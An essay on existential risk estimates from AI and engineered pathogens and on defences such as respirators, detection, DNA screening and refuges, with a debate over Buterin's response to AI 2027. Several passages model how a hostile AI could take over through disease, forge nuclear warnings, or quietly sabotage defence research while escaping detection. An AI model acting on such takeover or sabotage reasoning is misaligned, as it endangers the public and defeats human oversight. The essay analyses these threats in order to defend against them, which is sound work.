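Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, put existential risk at about 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology. She was arguing that some people should move from AI safety to biosecurity because biological risks, though smaller, were more neglected. For the biological figure, she largely deferred to Snyder-Beattie, then her colleague. The forecaster Eli Lifland asked whether that figure included attacks involving AI. Cotra guessed that it covered people using AI to make worse weapons or releasing something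 by accident, but not a misaligned AI using disease to take over.

On that reading, the 1 to 3% excludes cases in which an AI exploits human vulnerability to disease. Her figure for AI may include some of that risk, but she did not say how much. Her post also gives no end date for the 1 to 3% estimate, so it is hard to compare with estimates that cover a century.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) to debate and revise their estimates over several months. It used stricter definitions, counting humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, close to the minimum that Vermeer thinks could recover.

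| Estimate | Outcome and period | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause, next century | 1 in 6 |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, next century | 1 in 10 |
| Survey of risk experts, 2008 | Extinction from any cause before 2100 | 19% |
| Tournament, AI specialists | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
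| Tournament, biology specialists | Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.01% |
| Cotra, deferring to Snyder-Beattie | Existential risk from biology, no date given | 1 to 3% |

The tournament's median probability for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was several times its median for extinction. One participant, quoted in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, said that the difficulty of killing nearly everyone was perhaps the most common argument that AI would not cause extinction.

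Months of debate did little to narrow the disagreement between the specialists and the superforecasters. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust low estimates that assume slow progress in AI. It is less relevant to whether anyone could reach the last isolated communities. People who forecast the short-term questions well were also not noticeably more or less worried about extinction.

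ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad.

### Thorstad's case that the estimates are inflated

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks many of these numbers are far too high. He has criticised Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics in particular. On his blog, Reflective Altruism, he argues that when evidence shows one risk to be small, concern tends to move to another that is harder to check.

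The record of natural disasters gives his argument some support. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated in 2019, from how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's estimate for AI is nearly 900 times as high, and no comparable record supports it. The estimate could still be right, since a new technology cannot have a long record and its first catastrophe could cause extinction. But it reflects Ord's judgement far more than any measurement, and he offers it only as the right order of magnitude.

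Thorstad raised this objection in a comment on Cotra's post. He wrote that there was little evidence for existential risk from biology, that he had had great difficulty getting anyone to say what they were worried about, and that the answers he did get were not very plausible. Specialists say little partly because they avoid publishing details that might help an attacker. But outsiders still can't check the claim, so a high probability estimate should persuade them less when the reasons for it are secret.

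Snyder-Beattie answered with the example of mirror life, which he would consider an existential risk "if we were unprepared". This addresses much of Thorstad's complaint, because scientists have published both the mechanism and their doubts about it. The example makes it reasonable to put the biological risk above zero, but too much remains untested to tell whether the figure should be 3% or 0.03%.

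## Reducing the vulnerability

Snyder-Beattie's warning about mirror life applied to an unprepared world. His team has a plan to prepare, known as the "four pillars", which he described on 80,000 Hours. He thinks it could at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes, and he hoped to carry out most of it in about two and a half years. His more speculative claim is that good defences might discourage a hostile AI from using a biological weapon.

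### The four pillars

1. Respirators and other protective equipment keep a pathogen out of people's lungs when they have to go out.
2. Protected buildings give people somewhere safe to eat and sleep without a respirator.
3. Detection reveals an outbreak early, even if it causes no symptoms at first.
4. Vaccines and drugs eventually end the emergency.

Respirators, buildings and detection are mainly meant to keep people safe until vaccines and drugs are available. Snyder-Beattie wants most of the plan to be low-tech because it has to protect hundreds of millions of people within weeks. A filter also stops particles whatever genes they carry, so an attacker cannot easily design a pathogen to get past it.

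AI is another reason to stockpile protective equipment early. Designing a pathogen is mostly information work, which AI can do quickly, while making a billion masks takes factories and materials. An AI trying to protect people could therefore lose to a less capable one trying to harm them.

Attack is also far cheaper than defence. Snyder-Beattie estimates that protecting a country by vaccination can cost more than a thousand times as much as attacking it. But he treats whether defence can work at all as a separate question. An attacker could probably kill one person in a sealed box whatever the defender did. If ten people sat in ten connected boxes and the attacker could infect only one, the defender could save most of the others by blocking the connections.

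### What a respirator can do

The respirator he favours is a reusable silicone mask that filters out about 99% of particles. Its filters last about six months in use, and tests suggest a shelf life of 20 years. The mask cost about $50 when he spoke. He was fairly confident of reducing that to $10, which is 50 cents per person per year over 20 years of storage, and hoped for $5. At $10 each, masks for everyone on Earth would cost about $83 billion. He knew of no large government order except one from the US Department of Defense, and was helping to set up a non-profit to make and distribute the masks.

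Let c be the share of people's exposure to an infection that happens while they are wearing a respirator. If infections fall in proportion to the particles people breathe in, the reproduction number becomes

R = R0·(1 − 0.99c)

The epidemic shrinks if R is below 1. For an R0 of 6, that requires 1 − 0.99c < 1/6, so c must be above about 84%.

| R0 | R if respirators cover 80% of exposure | Coverage needed to shrink the epidemic |
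|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 84% |
| 10 | 2.08 | 91% |
| 15 | 3.12 | 94% |

For an R0 of 6, even a perfect filter would lower the share of exposure that people must cover by less than one percentage point. A bad fit would matter more. American workplace rules rate this type of mask at only a tenfold reduction in exposure, not the hundredfold reduction that Snyder-Beattie expects. With a tenfold reduction, people would have to cover about 93% of their exposure.

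The formula doesn't account for the mask also filtering the air its wearer breathes out, so exposure falls 10,000-fold when an infected person and the person they meet are both wearing one. If everyone took their masks off at unrelated times, 60% coverage would be enough for an R0 of 6. But people tend to unmask together, at meals and at home, which would keep the required coverage above 80%.

### Whether people could keep it up

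Such high coverage is hardest to reach at home. If a third of infections would normally happen there and nobody wears a mask at home, respirators could cover at most two thirds of exposure, and an R0 of 6 would fall only to about 2. People would also have to isolate sick relatives, meet fewer others or clean the air indoors. If those measures halved the reproduction number to 3, masks would need to cover 67% of exposure, which is about the most these households could manage.

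People would have a much stronger motive to wear masks than they had during COVID-19 if half of those infected were dying. The masks are unpleasant, though, because moisture collects inside them and they muffle speech, and a beard can break the seal. Snyder-Beattie said they fit about 90% of faces without training, but admitted that he had not yet worn one for a full working week. Frightened people would plausibly wear them for several weeks, but nobody knows whether they would do so for a year.

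A smaller stockpile could still keep essential services running. At $10 each, 30 million masks for workers in places such as power stations and water plants would cost $300 million, which a group of philanthropists could afford. Staff might also live at their workplaces for a time. In the earlier example of a power station, a disease that killed half the staff had a 47% chance of leaving at least one specialised job with nobody to do it. If protection cut deaths to 5% of staff, that chance would be less than one in 100,000.

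These workers would also keep the power on for a hostile AI, but they would be alive to disconnect its data centres. Snyder-Beattie pointed out that a conflict with an AI might require more people at work than an ordinary pandemic, including computer security staff and people sent to shut down data centres. A stockpile sized only for the usual essential workers might not cover these additional people or workers' families, and some workers would probably refuse to come in if their families had no protection.

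Protected buildings are less ready than respirators. In an ordinary epidemic, people can safely take their masks off at home if nobody there is infected. If something like mirror bacteria contaminated the outdoor air, they would also need a fan to blow filtered air into the house and keep unfiltered air from leaking in. Laboratories already use this method to keep mice without working immune systems alive. About 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to do this, according to Snyder-Beattie.

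He also suggests glycol vapour, the fog that theatres use, which damages and dries out airborne germs. Studies in the 1940s found that it reduced them about 10,000-fold, but he expects only about a 30-fold reduction in a building with normal air flow. Researchers would still have to confirm that people can safely breathe the vapour for months. He knew of nobody working full-time on instructions that would let ordinary households use such methods.

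### Earlier warning and faster vaccines

Doctors usually notice a new disease when patients arrive with unexplained symptoms. This worked well in Wuhan, where scientists sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first known cluster. But in Seattle, where the virus arrived during flu season, doctors sent some patients home without a test. An infection without symptoms would be even harder to notice.

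Sewage monitoring is a better defence against an infection that spreads slowly and silently than against a fast one. SecureBio Detection, an American project formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, looks for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage from more than 20 places. Snyder-Beattie expected it to be able to detect a new pathogen before 1% of a population had caught it, and agreed that this was quite late. Detecting it at 0.1% would take about ten times as much sequencing. If infections tripled every week, the warning would come only about two weeks earlier. For a disease that spread slowly and silently, it could come months or years earlier.

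An early warning is useful only if people respond. Governments could not start responding to a disease that threatened everyone until they knew it existed, but Snyder-Beattie thinks they might then spend on a scale similar to that of the United States by the end of the Second World War, when it was spending about 41% of its economy on the war.

COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year to arrive. International vaccine programmes aim to reduce this to 100 days, but Snyder-Beattie said that the omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. A vaccine that met the 100-day target would have arrived about two months too late.

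Vaccines that already exist when an outbreak starts would avoid this delay. According to Wiblin's interview with Moulange, several vaccines against whole families of viruses, such as all influenzas or all coronaviruses, were in phase 2 and phase 3 clinical trials at the start of 2026. Giving these vaccines to soldiers and essential workers in advance might deter some attackers. They would not help against a pathogen from another family, or one that damaged the immune system. After 40 years of research, there is still no vaccine against HIV, which infects the cells that a vaccine relies on.

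Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful about drugs in the long run. His "wrench hypothesis" is that anything that copies itself has to take in materials and assemble them with delicate parts, so some molecule should be able to jam those parts without harming people. An attacker could use the same science to find new poisons, but poisons do not copy themselves. The argument is reasonable in principle, but nobody can yet design, test and manufacture such a drug within weeks.

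### Screening DNA orders

Companies sell synthetic DNA and RNA to laboratories for ordinary research. Many check orders for dangerous sequences, but mostly by choice. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make these checks compulsory. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also signed, along with scientists, security officials and executives of companies that make DNA.

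The letter asks sellers to screen orders for dangerous sequences and keep records of what they sold and to whom, which investigators could use to trace an attack. It also asks sellers to check that customers are legitimate, as Mint's *Top AI CEOs Call for Law Protecting Against Biological Weapons* explained. The letter called its support "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds", according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

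Those duties would fall on DNA sellers, which makes the proposal easy for AI companies to support, even though they helped to create the threat, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observed in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. But two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed the open letter. So did Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, according to Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). The proposal's supporters therefore include companies that would bear its costs and at least one person who distrusts AI companies' warnings.

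According to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a Senate bill in February to require screening, with an exemption for clearly harmless material. The bill had not become law when the letter appeared. At the start of the year, the United States required screening only for federally funded research, and the European Union was considering a rule as part of a planned biotechnology law. Moulange's own institute calculated that compulsory screening would be worth its cost to Britain even if no other country acted.

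Screening DNA orders would hinder an AI that had to buy from a human company, however cleverly it had designed the sequence. Moulange noted that an older AI system might be good enough to recognise that the order was dangerous. But a law requiring screening in one country does not bind sellers elsewhere, and it would do little against a state with its own supplies or an AI that controlled such a state's laboratories.

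### Refuges and smaller arsenals

Even if every other measure against a disease failed, people could survive in places it never reached. New Zealand is an obvious candidate because it produces far more food than its people eat. But it closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its farms and lorries depend on imported fuel. Larger fuel reserves and local stocks of spare parts would let it stay isolated for longer.

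A purpose-built refuge would need people inside before an outbreak began, because nobody could be sure of getting in safely afterwards. Staff could rotate through a long quarantine, though even that might let in an infection that caused no symptoms for years. No government is publicly known to maintain a refuge intended to repopulate the world. Antarctic research stations come closest, but only about 1,000 people spend the winter there, and they depend on supplies from outside. Refuges reduce the chance of extinction but would not help prevent a takeover.

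Nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Further cuts would limit the damage from a war, but less than proportionally. In Lili Xia and colleagues' model, an India–Pakistan war uses about 6% as many weapons as a US–Russia war, with the same explosive power per weapon, but causes about 40% as much hunger, partly because it hits different cities.

Taking missiles off high alert would probably help against an AI that forged a warning, because leaders would have more time to discover the deception. Nuclear arms control made little progress in 2026. New START had expired, and the promised nuclear dialogue still had no date.

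### Would better defences deter an AI?

Snyder-Beattie suggested that protective measures could support "deterrence by denial", which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to work rather than by threatening to retaliate. This approach suits a conflict with an AI that people may be unable to find or punish.

The AI in the earlier example, which hopes to rebuild after the destruction, had a 50% chance of killing or disabling most people and a 10% chance of succeeding overall. If defences cut the 50% to 10%, its overall chance would fall to 2%. An AI with a 5% chance of getting what it wanted by waiting would attack without these defences but wait with them. An AI that was certain to be deleted next week would still attack, because a 2% chance is better than none. Denial therefore works only on an AI with something to lose, though the defences would still save lives if a desperate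 one attacked.

Defences can deter a hostile AI only if it knows about them and believes that they work. A secret stockpile would protect people but would not deter an attack. Governments can disclose fairly safely that they have respirators, because knowing about a filter does not help an attacker get through it. They would have to be more careful about revealing which pathogens their monitoring could miss.

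Snyder-Beattie acknowledges the plan's weaknesses. People make mistakes, and much of the plan has been shown to work only in theory. An AI might combine disease with cyberattacks or drones, and an earlier nuclear war could destroy the factories and power stations the plan relies on. The plan also assumes that someone stops the attacker after the first attack. A hidden AI might keep producing new pathogens, or trick people into making the next weapon while they believe they are making a cure.

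Moulange and Wiblin discussed the more basic objection that no defence matters against a superintelligence. Wiblin accepted that this might be true if AI went from human level to vastly superhuman in weeks. If progress is more gradual, a hostile AI would be only somewhat more capable than its opponents, and each extra obstacle would make an attack less attractive. Moulange added that even a superintelligence would need DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Defences are probably most valuable against weaker AI systems, which would have the most reason to use disease as a shortcut.

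### Buterin's argument and the replies

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers by 2030 while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories, the second strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

He estimated that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warning to infected people by 3 and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, reducing an R0 of 15, typical of measles, to about 0.83. These factors are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If they were 2, 1.5 and 1.2, the combined factor would be only 3.6, and measles would still spread with an R of about 4.

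Buterin thought a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and his figures do not cover mirror life or tiny drones. But a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to protect.

His argument assumes that the hostile AI does not control every local authority responsible for security, cannot disable all their defences by hacking, and does not persuade people that defence is unnecessary. He thinks software security will eventually favour defenders, because developers with capable AI could find the faults in their programs before releasing them. He may be right, but the attacks of summer 2026 suggest that defenders do not yet have the advantage.

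The LessWrong replies to *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* mostly disputed the preconditions. The AI researcher Abram Demski argued that a superintelligence would choose a better method than any people could think of in advance. He also pointed out that in the scenario, AI systems allied with the attacker would develop the defensive technology. Those systems could fail to produce anything that threatened their plans, or produce a bad version of it.

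The researcher Tom Davidson thought that an AI would risk exposure if it sabotaged work on defences. A company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. An excellent idea missing from the AI's list would be evidence of sabotage. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about whether the omission was suspicious. He said an AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only those that would stop it, much as a company can publicise minor reforms and avoid the important ones.

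Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and that slower AI progress would leave more time for defence. Yudkowsky doubted that people would use the time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before the first cases appeared, and noted that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in defence. The lack of large respirator orders years after the pandemic supports his doubt.

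The threat of sabotage is a good reason to choose simple defences and build them early. If people make, test and store silicone masks before a hostile AI exists, it cannot sabotage that work. It could much more easily sabotage Buterin's most ambitious idea, a wearable device that prints and injects treatments, because people would need advanced AI to design the device. Demski's other objection, that the AI would find another method, is harder to answer. But if a hostile AI had to use drones or robots instead of disease, it would need factories, which take longer to build and are easier to notice.

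### Measures that work whoever the attacker is

| Measure | Natural outbreaks and accidents | Human attackers | A hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators and clean air | Help | Help | Help, but not against drones or cyberattacks |
| Early detection | Helps | Helps | Helps if the AI cannot alter the results |
| Vaccines and drugs | Help | Help, unless the attacker designs around them | Help, but AI involved in making them could sabotage them |
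| DNA screening | Does little | Helps, except against states with their own supplies | Helps while the AI has to buy from human companies |
| Refuges | Help | Help | Help until the AI can search for survivors |
| Smaller nuclear arsenals | Limit the damage from an accidental war | Limit the damage | Limit the damage, but do not prevent deception |

Buterin would rather protect people ("armor the sheep") than catch every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"). He worries that a powerful AI could take over any system of universal surveillance built to catch attackers. Kokotajlo answered that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because body armour for everyone would be impractical. For disease, though, an equivalent of body armour exists and might cost $10. Both approaches are useful, but only protection helps when there is no attacker to catch.

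Governments may also have selfish reasons to invest in reducing these vulnerabilities. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become routine, and that a country that withstands them well could overtake one that developed advanced AI sooner. His argument is about economic and strategic competition, and most of the incidents he considers are far smaller than a catastrophe. But a power company could justify paying to be able to run its plant without a compromised network, and a city could justify storing masks, without first settling whether AI could kill everyone.
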